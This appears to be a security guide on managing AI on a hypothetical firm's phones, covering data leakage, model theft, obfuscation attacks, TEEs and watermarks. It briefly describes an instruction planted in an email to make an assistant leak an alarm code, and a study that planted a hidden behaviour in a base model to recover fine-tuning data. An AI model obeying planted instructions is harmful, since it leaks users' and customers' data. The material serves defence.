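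Employees commonly use AI on phones. In Verizon's 2025 Mobile Security Index, a survey of nearly 800 professionals (SecurityWeek's *Mobile Security*), 93% of organizations said their employees used generative AI on mobile devices in their daily work (Fierce Network's *Verizon*). It is harder to establish how much of this use is unapproved. Verizon's 2026 DBIR, as quoted in National Law Review's *Shadow AI Continues to Expose Company IP* (2026), counts 45% of employees as regular AI users on corporate devices, "authorized or not", whereas Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) says that employees' use of unapproved AI tripled to 45%. The DBIR's finding that 67% of users reach AI services through non-corporate accounts is better evidence of use outside the company's control, although it isn't specific to phones.

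The strongest independent data come from a British government survey that uses random probability sampling and includes small businesses, according to the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026 technical report*. Intertek's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025/2026* reports that 31% of businesses were using, adopting or considering AI, and that only 24% of those, or about 7% of all businesses, had practices for managing its security risks. These figures cover AI in general, so they can't confirm Lookout's claims about phones.

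The hypothetical firm can more easily measure how much of its own fleet has apps it can't see. Its 3,000 personal phones are 30% of the fleet, and enrolling them in work profiles would still not reveal employees' personal apps. Any company phones with work profiles add to that share.

### The inventory record and its tiers

Each record should give the model and its version, the file's hash, the data it reads, the actions it may take, where processing happens, how updates arrive, who owns it, and what staff would use if it failed. The hash lets an investigator check whether a phone has the approved file, but it doesn't show that the model works well. The permitted actions matter because a model that only displays text can do less damage than one that can also send a message.

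The Canadian Centre names three risk tiers for the inventory but does not define them. The firm could define them by the worst plausible result of a failure or attack. A system would be safety-critical if someone could be hurt, business-critical if the firm could lose customer data or be unable to do important work, and operational if staff could work around the problem with little harm. The firm's records for its app, one built-in assistant and one camera might then look like this (the details of the app and camera are invented).

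| Field | Field-service app | Gemini Intelligence on a company Pixel 10 | Depot camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Firm's own model, release 14 | Gemini Nano v3; server model unconfirmed | Supplier's vehicle detector, firmware 5.1 |
| File hash | One each for the iPhone and Android files | Unavailable; Android build number recorded instead | Supplier's hash for the firmware |
| Data read | Questions, site photographs, work orders | Content of the apps it uses; full extent unconfirmed | Video of the yard |
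| Actions permitted | Displays an answer | Carries out tasks in other apps | Sends an hourly count of vans |
| Where processing happens | On the phone | Presumably hybrid; split unconfirmed | On the camera, according to the supplier |
| Update path | New app version | Google's updates | Supplier's updates over the internet |
| Owner | Head of field operations | Head of mobile management | Depot manager |
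| Fallback | Paper manuals | Employee does the task | Someone counts the vans |
| Tier | Safety-critical | Business-critical | Operational |

The app is in the highest tier because it gives electrical advice, even though it can only display text. The assistant's record has several unconfirmed entries. The firm should leave them visible, each with an owner and a due date, rather than fill them with guesses from marketing material. Until they are resolved, the firm should assume that the assistant can read customer data in any app it can operate. If the firm blocks it from work apps and confirms that the block works, the assistant could move down to the operational tier.

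The depot manager can test the supplier's claim about the camera by checking how much data it sends, without decrypting anything. An hourly count takes up a few kilobytes a day, while video at 2 megabits per second takes up 900 megabytes an hour, so uploaded footage would stand out in the network records. If the camera does upload footage, the firm has a privacy problem and should reconsider the tier.

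The firm can keep one record, with a list of the devices attached, for all cameras with the same model, firmware and use, instead of 500 separate records. An identical camera that also controls when a heavy gate closes needs its own record in the safety-critical tier, because the gate could crush a pedestrian the camera misses.

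## Data leakage from devices that run AI

An inventory entry that reads "on the phone" records where the model runs, but not how the data reached it, what else on the phone kept a copy, or where the answer went. Vendors' privacy claims often have the same gap. In *About Android AICore*, a help page for phone owners, Google promises that sensitive information processed through AICore is "never sent to the cloud or to Google". The claim is credible within its scope. Google tells developers that AICore has no direct internet access and that even its model downloads pass through a separate open-source service. But the promise covers only the tasks that AICore performs, such as suggesting replies and summarizing recordings. The app that requested a summary can still upload it, and the Gemini assistant on the same phone operates under much looser terms.

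### Tracing one message

Suppose a customer emails one of the firm's technicians the alarm code for a plant room and adds that the building will be empty next week. The technician asks the phone's assistant to summarize the email and text the summary to a colleague.

The assistant first has to read the email, either through a connection to the mail app or from the screen. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* lists screen content among the data that Gemini's mobile apps collect, along with contacts and logs of calls and messages. When Gemini operates another app to carry out a task, it also takes screenshots, which can include anything visible in that app. A screenshot of an inbox also shows the subject lines of other customers' emails, so the assistant receives more than the technician meant to share.

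The phone may also have processed the email before the technician asked anything. Assistants answer questions about past messages by searching an index of personal content that the phone prepares in advance. According to Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, Siri Suggestions learns from emails, messages, images and browsing history on the device, and Apple does not store the suggestions on its servers. An index can hold a second copy of the alarm code, and it combines material that was previously held in separate apps. An assistant can also retain some of what it has learned after the original is deleted. Google warns that deleting an email from an app connected to Gemini may not affect Gemini for days.

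During inference, the email is also in the phone's memory, where an attacker who has taken over the operating system can read it. Wu and colleagues point out that the Linux kernel at the core of Android has 40 million lines of code and 9,756 reported vulnerabilities. NCC Group notes that flaws in graphics and neural chips can also leak data from a model running locally. These attacks take skill, and someone who controls the whole phone could usually read the email in the mail app anyway, so the model adds little to the damage for this one message. It adds more when the assistant has just collected a month of customer correspondence into a single prompt.

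Logs can also leak data. In the February 2026 version of its Siri notice, Apple says that the phone keeps a history of requests and that Apple may keep transcripts for up to two years. Apple files the transcripts under a random identifier that changes several times an hour, not under the user's account. This offers little protection if the transcript itself names the customer and the building. Apple has since replaced that assistant with Siri AI, so the firm should read the current terms.

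Crash reports are an easily overlooked source of leaks. If an app fails while handling the request, its report may contain fragments of the prompt. Google lists crash and debug information among the data it collects from Gemini's apps. The invented firm's own app may send crash reports to an outside company. If a developer attaches the technician's last question to each report to make faults easier to reproduce, that company receives whatever the technician typed.

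Synchronization can copy the data to other devices. Apple's February notice describes end-to-end encryption for Siri's personalization data and a small sample of requests, which keeps Apple from reading them in transit. But the technician's other devices can read them, and one of those may be a family tablet that the firm doesn't manage. Phone backups can also copy the firm's app and its chat history, unless the developers exclude that history.

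The firm can run this trace itself with a made-up alarm code. A tester sends the code to a test phone, asks the assistant about it, and then searches the app's logs, crash reports and backups for the same digits. The firm can't search Apple's or Google's servers, so it has to rely on those companies' documents for that part of the trace.

### When the request goes to a server

Apple's and Google's assistants both process some requests on the device and others on servers, and the terms for server processing depend on which service handles the request. Apple says that a task needing more computing power than the device has may go to Private Cloud Compute. Making an image in the Image Playground app, for example, sends the user's description to a server. Google has at least three arrangements for data on Android phones, and using a work account also changes the terms.

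| Where the request goes | Example | What the vendor promises |
|---|---|---|
| AICore, on the phone | Suggested replies in WhatsApp | The data is never sent to Google |
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Image Playground | No storage and no access by Apple |
| Google's Private AI Compute | Recorder summaries on Pixel phones | No access, even by Google |
| Gemini, personal account | A question about what is on the screen | Saved for 18 months by default; people review some chats |
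| Gemini, work account | The same question | The employer's administrator sets how long Google saves chats |

The invented firm's inventory did not confirm which parts of Gemini Intelligence run on the phone and which run on a server. Google's *Android's Agentic Future* partly resolves this. Google uses technologies such as Private AI Compute for data that proactive features process in the background, for example Magic Cue, which offers suggestions unprompted. Many other Gemini Intelligence features use the same infrastructure as Google's ordinary products, so the firm should not assume that every feature gets the stronger protection of these technologies.

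The ordinary terms matter most for the 3,000 personal phones, where technicians are likely to use personal accounts. Google tells these users not to enter confidential information that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. It disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, but it keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes the originals. Screenshots from automated tasks can also go to reviewers.

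If a user turns off Gemini's Keep Activity setting, Google stores new chats for 72 hours and does not train its models on them unless the user submits feedback. People may still review chats to protect Google, its users and the public. Turning the setting off also disconnects Google Workspace, including Gmail, so a technician with a personal account who wants Gemini to read work email through that connection has to leave the setting on and accept storage beyond 72 hours. On a work account, administrators can choose a retention period, such as 3 months, or turn history off, in which case Google still stores chats for 72 hours.

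Apple's and Google's protected servers are much better places for an alarm code. Apple may still record the approximate size of a request to Private Cloud Compute, which feature was used and how long it took, but not the content. Apple's promise not to record content doesn't automatically extend to other companies' AI. Under Apple's *Improve Siri and Dictation & Privacy*, someone who enabled the ChatGPT extension and agreed to help improve Siri allowed Apple to store their requests to the extension, including audio.

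Private Cloud Compute used to run only on Apple's own hardware. In June 2026, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that the service's most demanding requests would run on NVIDIA chips in Google's data centers. Apple devices will send data only to software that Apple has cryptographically approved. Attestation of any component that could leak user data if compromised must rest on at least two independent vendors, so that one dishonest or hacked supplier can't vouch for a fake machine. Apple also promised to publish all the software for inspection. But it said the Google servers would reach full protection gradually over the summer, so a firm with very sensitive data should ask whether all the protections are in place.

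Google made an even plainer promise when it introduced Private AI Compute. Yagnik (2025), a Google vice president, wrote in *Private AI Compute* that the data is available to the user and "not even Google". A review that Google commissioned from NCC Group supports a slightly weaker claim. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) spent 100 person-days on the system and concluded in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* that it gives strong protection against a rogue employee. But they found that Google as an organization could still expose the data, for example by having its central authorization system approve altered software.

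They think the user has to trust whoever builds the chip that sees the plain text, because a chip can't practically run a large model on data that stays encrypted throughout. The known methods for doing so are slower by many orders of magnitude. For the invented firm, Private AI Compute should be adequate against hackers and dishonest administrators. It offers less assurance against a decision by Google itself, presumably including one forced by a government.

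The review also excluded the phone apps that use the service. Most of the escape points in the technician's request were on the phone, so a favorable server review doesn't show that those points are secure. Even on the server, Anderson and colleagues report that Google removes user data from crash dumps "as much as possible" and requires more than one person to approve access to them, which suggests that some user data could remain in the dumps.

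Both companies let users see some of this traffic. On an iPhone, the Apple Intelligence & PCC Report lists requests sent to Private Cloud Compute or to AI extensions, once someone turns it on. Pixel phones show Private AI Compute requests in their network logs. Neither record covers the firm's whole fleet, but a tester could turn on both for a week, perform the twenty tasks technicians do most often, and replace several of the inventory's "unconfirmed" entries with observations.

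### Leaks from AI apps

The largest known leaks from mobile AI apps have had ordinary causes. In early 2026, 404 Media reported that Chat & Ask AI had exposed about 300 million messages from more than 25 million users. The app passes questions to other companies' models, but the leak came from the app's data storage rather than from those models. Its maker, Codeway, had misconfigured Firebase, a Google service that many apps use to store data, which gave outsiders access.

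Cybernews described a similar failure in October 2025. Two AI companion apps, Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat, left a message-handling server without access controls, exposing more than 43 million messages and over 600,000 images and videos from about 400,000 users.

Another common fault is embedding a password or access key in the app itself, where anyone who unpacks the app can find it. Cybernews examined about 38,000 Android apps that advertised AI features and found at least one embedded secret in 72% of them. That figure overstates the share of dangerous apps, because it counts identifiers that don't give access to anything by themselves. But an embedded key to a database of conversations could expose those conversations to anyone who finds it.

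Such faults existed long before chatbots, but they can do more harm in AI apps because people tell a chatbot about their health, their employer and their customers, and the app stores it all as readable text. Running the model locally does not protect these conversations if the app also saves them to a cloud database. The invented firm should test its own app by trying to read that database without an account, and again as one technician looking for another's chats.

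Some faults are specific to AI. In February 2026, BleepingComputer reported that Microsoft's Copilot Chat had been summarizing emails with confidentiality labels, even where customers had set a policy to prevent this. Microsoft blamed a coding error and said nobody had seen information they weren't already entitled to see, but did not say how many organizations were affected. Although the case wasn't specific to phones, it shows that an assistant may still read an email whose label stops people from forwarding it.

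In June 2025, TechCrunch and others found people's conversations with the Meta AI chatbot, some with personal details, in the app's public feed. Users had apparently pressed "Share" without realizing who would see the conversations. No attacker was involved, and the database worked as intended. A clearer button would probably have prevented much of this exposure.

### What the weights can reveal

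Deleting chat history doesn't remove private data that the firm used to train its model. *A Survey* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of attack on this data. Membership inference determines whether a particular record was in the training set. Model inversion tries to reconstruct the training data from the model's outputs.

Both exploit the probabilities that a language model assigns to each possible next token. Training raises these probabilities for the text the model was trained on, so if the firm fine-tuned its model on old work orders, a real customer's alarm code may get a higher probability than an invented one. Someone who has the model's weights can calculate these probabilities directly, and a four-digit code has only 10,000 possible values to try.

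How much a model memorizes varies widely. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper et al., 2025) measured memorization in models with published weights. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 42% of the first Harry Potter book well enough to reproduce short passages at least half the time. It had memorized most other books far less. The web contains many copies and quotations of Harry Potter, and a 70-billion-weight model is much too large for a phone, so this result is weak evidence about whether a small model would memorize a work order it saw once.

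Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, tested models closer to the firm's situation, with between 3 and 32 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model on 5,000 examples and then tried to recover the questions in them. In the most successful realistic test, they recovered 76.3% of the questions word for word, but they had first planted a hidden behavior in the base model to make this possible. The figure therefore shows what a dishonest supplier of the base model might achieve, and a thief with an ordinary model should expect much less.

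The firm can measure leakage from its own model, which neither experiment did, by adding a few hundred invented work orders, with invented alarm codes, to a test version of the training data. If the model trained on that data assigns those codes a higher probability than random codes, it would probably reveal real codes too.

If a model has memorized customer data, every copy on an unenrolled personal phone breaks the rule in the firm's risk appetite statement about erasing such data. The firm can't delete one customer's data from the weights as it would delete a row from a database. It would have to retrain the model and replace all 10,000 copies, some of which may be offline or already stolen.

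Differential privacy can reduce the exposure by limiting how much any one record can influence the training and adding random noise, though this usually makes the model somewhat less accurate. For alarm codes, a simpler solution is to remove them before training. The model needs to learn how technicians diagnose a fault, and it can look up a particular building's code in an encrypted database that the firm can erase.

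### Android's AISeal

In October 2026 Google announced Android on-device AI seal, or AISeal, a system to protect the personal data that assistants use on a phone (Ang and Jiang, 2026, *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI*). It addresses the index problem from the technician's example, in which a single store holds the contents of many apps.

AISeal uses a protected virtual machine, which behaves like a separate small computer inside the phone. A layer of software beneath Android, a hypervisor called pKVM, blocks Android from accessing the virtual machine's memory. Ang and Jiang say the design should keep personal data isolated even if an attacker takes over the whole operating system. Google says pKVM has passed a formal security certification, but that certification doesn't cover every AI service that Google or a phone maker might run on top of it.

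If the technician asks when the next visit to the plant room is, the assistant in the full design searches the personal database inside the virtual machine, and a model there composes the answer. Only the answer passes back to Android, while the emails and calendar entries it is based on stay in the virtual machine. Several AI services can share the same virtual machine to save memory and battery, and internal access controls are meant to keep them from seeing one another's raw data. Google currently uses its AppSearch software for the database, but phone makers can substitute their own.

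AISeal could not yet run on-device inference when it was announced. Ang and Jiang write that this will come "via future integrations with AICore". Until then, a request that uses Gemini Nano presumably has to move some personal data out of the protected area for the model to read. Farina, Della Corte and colleagues point out in *AnBridge* that moving AI software into a protected virtual machine also takes effort, because developers have to work with a new programming model. The firm should therefore record AISeal as protection for stored data on phones where it can confirm that AISeal is present, and wait for evidence before recording that AISeal protects prompts during inference.

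Even the finished AISeal system would not prevent several of the technician's leaks. The original email in the mail app, the question as the technician types it, and the answer once it appears on the screen are all outside the virtual machine. Wu and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their secure system for phones, which can't stop a compromised operating system from stealing what an ordinary app sends to the model or receives from it. AISeal also has no control over requests that the phone sends to Gemini's ordinary servers.

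Isolation also does not ensure that the right person gets the answer. If the technician has two contacts called Sam, the assistant might text the alarm code to the one who left for a competitor last year. This could happen even if the database, the model and the virtual machine all worked correctly and the technician authorized the message. Google warns that Gemini can make mistakes, such as unexpectedly sharing data with third parties. An attacker could cause the same kind of leak deliberately by planting an instruction in an email.

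Where the settings allow it, the firm could require the assistant to show the full message and the recipient's number before sending anything. But people soon learn to tap "Send" without reading. It would be safer to keep alarm codes out of email and let technicians look them up in the firm's app, which the assistant should not be able to read.

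## Copying of models from devices, and what protection achieves

Keeping alarm codes out of the training data protects the firm's customers, but it doesn't stop anyone from copying the model. Even if the app encrypts the stored weights, the phone has to decrypt them to calculate an answer, and someone who has modified the phone may be able to read them from memory at that moment.

A thief may not need the weights. The app contains code that passes a question to the model and returns the answer, and someone who controls the phone can run that code to use the model without paying, or to collect enough answers to train an imitation. Even a protection that hides the weights perfectly may therefore fail to prevent unauthorized use.

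### The evidence from real apps

*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) was the first large study and is now mainly of historical interest. It examined 46,753 Android apps from US and Chinese app stores and found on-device models in 1,468 of them. In 602 of those apps (41%), the model file was unencrypted, so anyone who unpacked the app could copy it. For the others, the researchers ran the apps on their own phone and looked for the decrypted model in memory. They deliberately used simple methods to find out what a competent but not especially skilled thief could do.

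"Mind Your Weight(s)" reports extracting models from 66% of the apps that used protection. It also reports that the 18 distinct models extracted could affect 347 apps, or 43% of those with protected models. The two percentages presumably have different bases, so neither is a precise success rate. The second figure shows how widely apps share models. Many developers license face recognition or document scanning from the same few suppliers, so a theft from one customer's app can expose the model used in all the others.

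Ren, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *DeMistify*, tested reusing models instead of extracting them. Their tool finds the functions through which an app calls its model, then calls them with inputs the researchers choose, so no one has to decrypt or understand the model file. They tried it on 1,511 popular Android apps collected in September 2021, and it worked in 1,250 (83%). They counted a success only if the reused model gave the same result as the app itself.

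The tool succeeded in 38 of the 85 apps with encrypted models and in 940 of the 1,025 with models in custom formats, which standard software can't read. It succeeded less often on unencrypted models in standard formats (274 of 401) than on those in custom formats, so the failures probably had more to do with quirks of the apps and limits of the research tools than with how well the developers had protected their models.

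More recent evidence suggests that developers still rarely encrypt their models. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (*THEMIS*, 2025) found 1,345 unencrypted models and only 21 encrypted ones in 403 Google Play apps. They extracted all of the unencrypted models and 19 of the encrypted ones, whereas Sun and colleagues' older method recovered only 7 of the 21. The sample is small, but the result is a reason not to assume that encryption that withstands today's tools will withstand next year's.

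These studies mostly covered small models for tasks such as recognizing faces and editing photographs. The models in the THEMIS sample were no larger than about 150 MB, while a language model can be a gigabyte or more. A thief would need more time and storage to copy the invented firm's model, but the phone still has to decrypt the model to run it.

### What a copy costs the owner

Sun and colleagues identify two ways a stolen model costs its owner money. Someone else benefits from the owner's investment in data, staff and computing without paying for it, and a competitor with the same model can charge less. They estimate that the loss can reach millions of dollars, depending on the app's revenue and the model's development cost. Many of the models they extracted were commercial products in their own right.

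The invented firm sells repairs rather than models. If it fine-tuned a model with public weights, such as Gemma 4, a thief would gain only the fine-tuning, because anyone can download the base model. Suppose the firm spent $200,000 sorting old work orders and training the model. A competitor with a copy would save some of that money, but it would still have to hire technicians and win customers, and the firm could keep using its own model.

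Even a model with little commercial value can do harm if an attacker copies it, because the attacker can probe the copy for memorized customer data or search it without limit for inputs that mislead it. If someone steals the vehicle detector used in the 500 cameras, its supplier bears the commercial loss, but the firm bears the consequences if the thief uses the copy to learn how to fool the cameras.

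### Encrypting the file

Encryption has the lowest overhead of the protections. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that decrypting 8 GB of weights took 0.9 seconds on a development board. At that rate, a 1 GB model would take about a tenth of a second to decrypt each time the app loads it.

Encryption stops someone who has only the app's installation file from copying the model, provided the key isn't in the same file, but it doesn't stop someone who runs the app on a phone they control. The firm can make copying harder by keeping the key on a server and releasing it only to phones that pass attestation. A thief would then need a phone that passes the check but still lets them read the app's memory. However, technicians would have to connect before the model would work. If the app stores the key so that they can work offline, such as in basements, a thief can use the stored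 key too.

Huang and colleagues note in their survey of mobile AI security that custom encryption and unusual AI software make models considerably harder to extract. Unfamiliar decryption functions also caused some of the failures in the THEMIS tests. These defenses work largely because automated tools look for common methods, so they protect less against someone willing to study one valuable app by hand.

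### Obfuscation and locks

Obfuscation disguises a model or its code without changing the model's answers. The tool ModelObfuscator, for example, renames the parts of a model, hides its weights and adds unnecessary layers. According to Huang and colleagues' survey, it slows the model by only about 1%, but increases memory use by about 20% and adds between 3.2 and 59.8 MB to the app. If a 1 GB language model needed 20% more memory, it would use another 200 MB, which is a lot for an app that can rely on only 2 GB.

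The developers of ModelObfuscator later found that an attacker could defeat it by observing the app as it ran. Their next tool, DynaMO, spreads the information over pairs of operations, so that neither operation makes sense alone. DynaMO reduced the share of weights that an attacker could extract from 98.76% to 52.52%, but used 28.1% more memory. According to the survey, such tools have a limit because, however a developer scrambles the pieces, the phone has to combine them into the original calculation to get the right answer, and an attacker can watch it do so.

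Many developers instead obfuscate their app's code by giving its functions meaningless names. This did not stop Ren and colleagues, whose tool doesn't rely on names. The tool worked in 726 of 821 apps with obfuscated code (88%) and in 524 of 690 apps without it (76%).

MMGuard, another method described in the survey, locks a model to its app by changing the model so that it gives useful answers only with a key derived from the app and its owner's signature. The app also won't run an altered model. MMGuard worked on 37 of 43 apps and added an average of 449 milliseconds to the model's startup time. But the checks run on the phone, where an attacker can study and remove them, and they don't protect against someone who uses the model through the original app.

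### Running the whole model in a TEE

Running the whole model in a TEE protects it much better, but was very slow until recently. Two research systems from 2026 can run a full language model in a TEE almost as fast as it runs unprotected.

In TZ-LLM, the phone starts computing with the first weights while it is still loading and decrypting the later ones. This works because a language model always uses its weights in the same order. The secure and normal parts of the phone take turns using the neural chip. To keep the secure part small, the researchers gave it only about 1,000 lines of code for running the chip and left the rest of the chip's software, which they estimate at over 60,000 lines, in the normal part.

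Wang and colleagues compared TZ-LLM with an unprotected version that loads its weights in the same way. TZ-LLM took 5.2% to 28.3% longer to produce the first word of an answer, depending on the model and the task, and produced the rest 1.3% to 4.9% more slowly. If an unprotected model takes 2 seconds to begin answering, the protected one would take at most about 2.6 seconds, a difference a technician might not notice.

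FlexServe, the other system, uses scattered pages of memory and makes them invisible to the operating system, which took 0.57 seconds on a busy test board. TrustZone can protect only a few unbroken stretches of memory, and clearing 8 GB in one piece took 6.44 seconds. Wang and colleagues had rejected FlexServe's technique because it slowed other apps by 2.0% on average and by up to 9.8% in their tests. Wu and colleagues reduce this slowdown by turning the protection off when nobody has used the model for a while, and in their tests other apps kept 97.2% of their normal performance. FlexServe generated text 0.57% to 6.29% more slowly than an unprotected system and produced the first word on average ten times faster than a plain TEE design.

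The speed penalty is therefore no longer a good reason to reject this approach. The larger obstacle is that an app developer can't adopt it alone. Both systems are prototypes on development boards, and the device's manufacturer must sign FlexServe's secure program. The invented firm would need every manufacturer of its technicians' phones, including their personal ones, to cooperate. Huang and colleagues' survey also finds that no widely adopted software yet lets ordinary developers run their models in a phone's TEE.

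Neither system covers physical attacks on the hardware or side-channel attacks, which use clues such as timing or power use to infer what a chip is calculating. TrustZone doesn't encrypt the memory it isolates, so someone with laboratory equipment might still read the weights from their own phone. The model must also still answer queries, so a thief can collect the answers and use them to train an imitation.

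### Splitting the work between the TEE and the graphics chip

Before these systems, researchers had tried to keep the secrets in the TEE while letting the phone's fast graphics or neural chip do most of the work. Nearly all the arithmetic in a language model is multiplication of an input X by a matrix, or grid, of weights W. In this approach, the TEE therefore disguises W as another matrix, O(W), and gives that to the chip. The chip multiplies X by O(W), and the TEE uses its secret knowledge of the disguise to recover XW from the result.

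The disguise in this small example is a matrix L, called a mask, which the TEE adds to the weights:

```
W = | 2  1 |     L = | 3  1 |     O(W) = W + L = | 5  2 |
    | 0  3 |         | 6  2 |                    | 6  5 |
```

If the input X is (1, 2), the true answer XW is (2, 7), because 1×2 + 2×0 = 2 and 1×1 + 2×3 = 7. The chip has only the disguised matrix, so it calculates (17, 12) instead.

The TEE now has to subtract XL, the mask's contribution. It made L by multiplying a column (1, 2) by a row (3, 1), which makes the mask "low-rank". It can therefore multiply X by the column to get 1×1 + 2×2 = 5, then multiply 5 by the row to get (15, 5). Subtracting (15, 5) from (17, 12) leaves (2, 7), the correct answer.

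The shortcut saves nothing on a matrix this small. But Qwen2.5-1.5B, one of the models researchers have used to test such schemes, has matrices with 1,536 rows and columns. Multiplying one row of input by a matrix of that size takes about 2.4 million multiplications. If the mask is made from two columns and two rows, the TEE can remove it with 6,144 multiplications, 384 times fewer. A completely random mask would hide the weights much better, but removing it would take the TEE as long as doing the original multiplication.

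### A weakness that several schemes share

The mask in the example shifts the weights along only one direction, because both of its columns, (3, 6) and (1, 2), are multiples of (1, 2). It doesn't change the weights at right angles to that direction, so anyone with the disguised matrix can recover this part of the original by doubling the top number in each column and subtracting the bottom one. For the first column, this gives 2×2 − 0 = 4 in W and 2×5 − 6 = 4 in the disguised matrix. For the second column, it gives −1 in both. In a matrix with 1,536 rows, a mask made from two columns hides two directions and leaves 1,534 exposed.

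Zhou, Li and colleagues showed in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (September 2026) that a family of published schemes has a version of this flaw. These schemes disguise weights in up to four ways: adding a low-rank mask, changing a small number of entries, shuffling the columns or rescaling them. Zhou and colleagues proved that every practical combination of the four reduces to a single formula, then developed an attack on that formula.

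The attack works because the direction of each column largely survives. Shuffling only moves a column, and rescaling changes only its length. Altering a few entries barely changes its direction, and a low-rank mask leaves most of that direction exposed. Fine-tuning usually changes a public base model only slightly, so the attacker can match the surviving directions to the public model's columns and fill in what is missing. Using a public base model therefore reduces what the firm can lose but makes the theft easier.

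The researchers tested five published schemes, and a combination of all four disguises, on three language models that classify text (BERT-Base, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B) and one model that classifies images (ViT-Base). They assumed that the attacker controls the phone, can identify the public base model, and has labeled examples equal to at most 1% of the original training data.

| What the attacker has besides the examples | Average accuracy of the resulting copy |
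|---|---|
| Only the public base model | 62.51% |
| The base model and weights disguised by one of the five schemes | 90.33% to 90.63% |
| The base model and weights disguised in all four ways | 89.97% |
| The real weights | 91.11% |

The disguises therefore gave almost no protection against this attack. Most of the results come from single runs, and none measures how well a stolen model writes text, so they don't show exactly how good a copy of the firm's model would be. But the flaw is in the algebra of the disguise and doesn't depend on the model's task, so the firm shouldn't expect its language model for repair advice to be safe.

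Sellers of such protection may quote a different figure. One of the five schemes, NNSplitter, hides only 0.002% of the weights in secure hardware, and Huang and colleagues' survey reports that this reduces the accuracy of an unauthorized copy to 10%. That figure is for the disguised model used without repair. After the attack repaired the NNSplitter copies, their average accuracy was 90.54%. A buyer should ask how well a copy works after someone has tried to repair it using the public base model.

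Zhou and colleagues also found that changing the mask on a model's weights more often can make the model easier to steal. Each change gives the attacker another masked version of the same weights, and comparing the versions reveals which part is the mask. Frequent key changes may therefore be a weakness, even if a supplier advertises them as a protection.

They then designed a stronger scheme, in which each column the chip receives is a mixture of several real columns. The scheme also mixes the rows and disguises the input. Against the same attack, the average accuracy of the copies fell to 62.23%, about what an attacker could achieve without the disguised weights. But on one task, judging whether a text is positive or negative, the copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B reached 66.94%, compared with 51.17% from the public model alone.

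The new scheme is about as slow as the older ones. In the prototype, one of BERT-Base's 12 blocks took 903 milliseconds. The graphics chip's calculations took about 5 milliseconds of that, and moving data and removing the disguise took most of the rest. A commercial version would probably be faster.

More importantly, the researchers tested the new scheme with their existing attack, without adapting it, and they claim no general guarantee of security. The older schemes also withstood the attacks their designers tried. Until someone has made a serious attempt to break the new scheme, the firm should treat it as a way to delay a thief. Running the whole model in a TEE is safer where it's available, because the graphics or neural chip never handles the weights outside the protected area.

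### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden behavior that helps an owner recognize a stolen model. The owner makes the model give a particular wrong answer whenever the input contains a trigger, such as a small square in the corner of a picture. If a suspicious app appears, the owner submits pictures with the trigger and counts how often the app gives that answer. An independently developed model would rarely give it.

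Developers normally add a watermark during training, but THEMIS can add one to a finished model inside an Android app. The researchers intended it as a service that app stores could offer to developers who lack the skills to add a watermark themselves. It succeeded in 327 of the 403 apps (81.14%), where the app still worked and gave the chosen answer to the trigger. It failed when an app resisted modification or when the tool couldn't extract an encrypted model.

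Huang and colleagues compared 100 watermarked models with 100 clean ones to decide when a match counts as evidence, and set the threshold at 40%. An owner who submits 50 trigger pictures would therefore need to get the chosen answer at least 20 times. The watermark can make the model less accurate. Accuracy fell by 12.76 percentage points in the worst case, where the researchers had none of the original kind of data, and by less than 1 point when they had plenty of suitable data. A firm that has its own training data should therefore be able to add a watermark with little loss of accuracy.

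A watermark can support a claim of ownership after a model is stolen, but it doesn't prevent the theft. To use it, the owner has to find the stolen model and be able to send it inputs. A competitor that uses the copy internally may never be discovered. According to the survey of mobile AI security, a thief may also disrupt the watermark by converting the model to another format or by filtering its inputs and outputs. However, the THEMIS watermarks survived three standard methods of training an imitation from a model's answers.

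Huang and colleagues tested mainly image models and only two small text classifiers, so the results may not carry over to the firm's language model. If the firm tries a watermark anyway, the trigger should be something no technician would type, such as a nonsense fault code, and the response should be a harmless odd phrase rather than incorrect electrical advice. The firm should also deposit a dated record of the trigger and response with a lawyer before the release. Without that record, a thief could claim that the firm discovered the odd behavior later and only then called it a watermark.

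### Whether to ship the model

No protection that an app developer can apply alone reliably prevents copying. The owner should therefore assume that someone will eventually copy the model, and decide mainly on whether it could tolerate that.

| If a competitor or criminal had a copy | What to do |
|---|---|
| The owner could absorb the harm | Ship the model with inexpensive protection |
| The harm would come mainly from a part that users rarely need offline | Ship a less valuable model and keep that part on a server |
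| The owner could not accept the harm | Keep the model on a server, even if users lose offline access |

Inexpensive protection consists of encrypting the model file, storing the key separately, and perhaps tying the model to the app. Any further protection is justified only by the delay it causes, and the value of that delay depends on how quickly the model goes out of date. If obfuscation delays a competitor by one month and the firm replaces its model every three months, the competitor loses a third of the copy's useful life. If the model will remain valuable for five years, a month's delay makes little difference.

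If a phone maker offered to run the firm's model in a trusted execution environment (TEE), the model would be harder to copy, but only from phones that support it. If the firm also put the same model on older, unprotected phones, a thief could copy it from one of those. To prevent this, the firm would have to give the older phones a less valuable model or none.

The firm's leaders have accepted that a competitor may obtain the app's model, and technicians need to use it in basements. The firm should therefore ship the model with inexpensive protection and spend the rest of the budget on other work, such as checking that the model hasn't memorized customer data. If the app only summarized notes, the firm could use the phone's built-in model instead and would have no weights of its own to be copied.

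Now suppose an equipment manufacturer lets the firm train a model on the manufacturer's confidential service manuals, on condition that the manuals don't reach competitors. Most repairs involve a few common faults that the firm's own work orders already cover. The firm could train a second model on those work orders and put it on the phones, and keep the model trained on the manuals on a server for the rarer faults. To use the server model, technicians would sometimes have to climb the stairs to get a signal.

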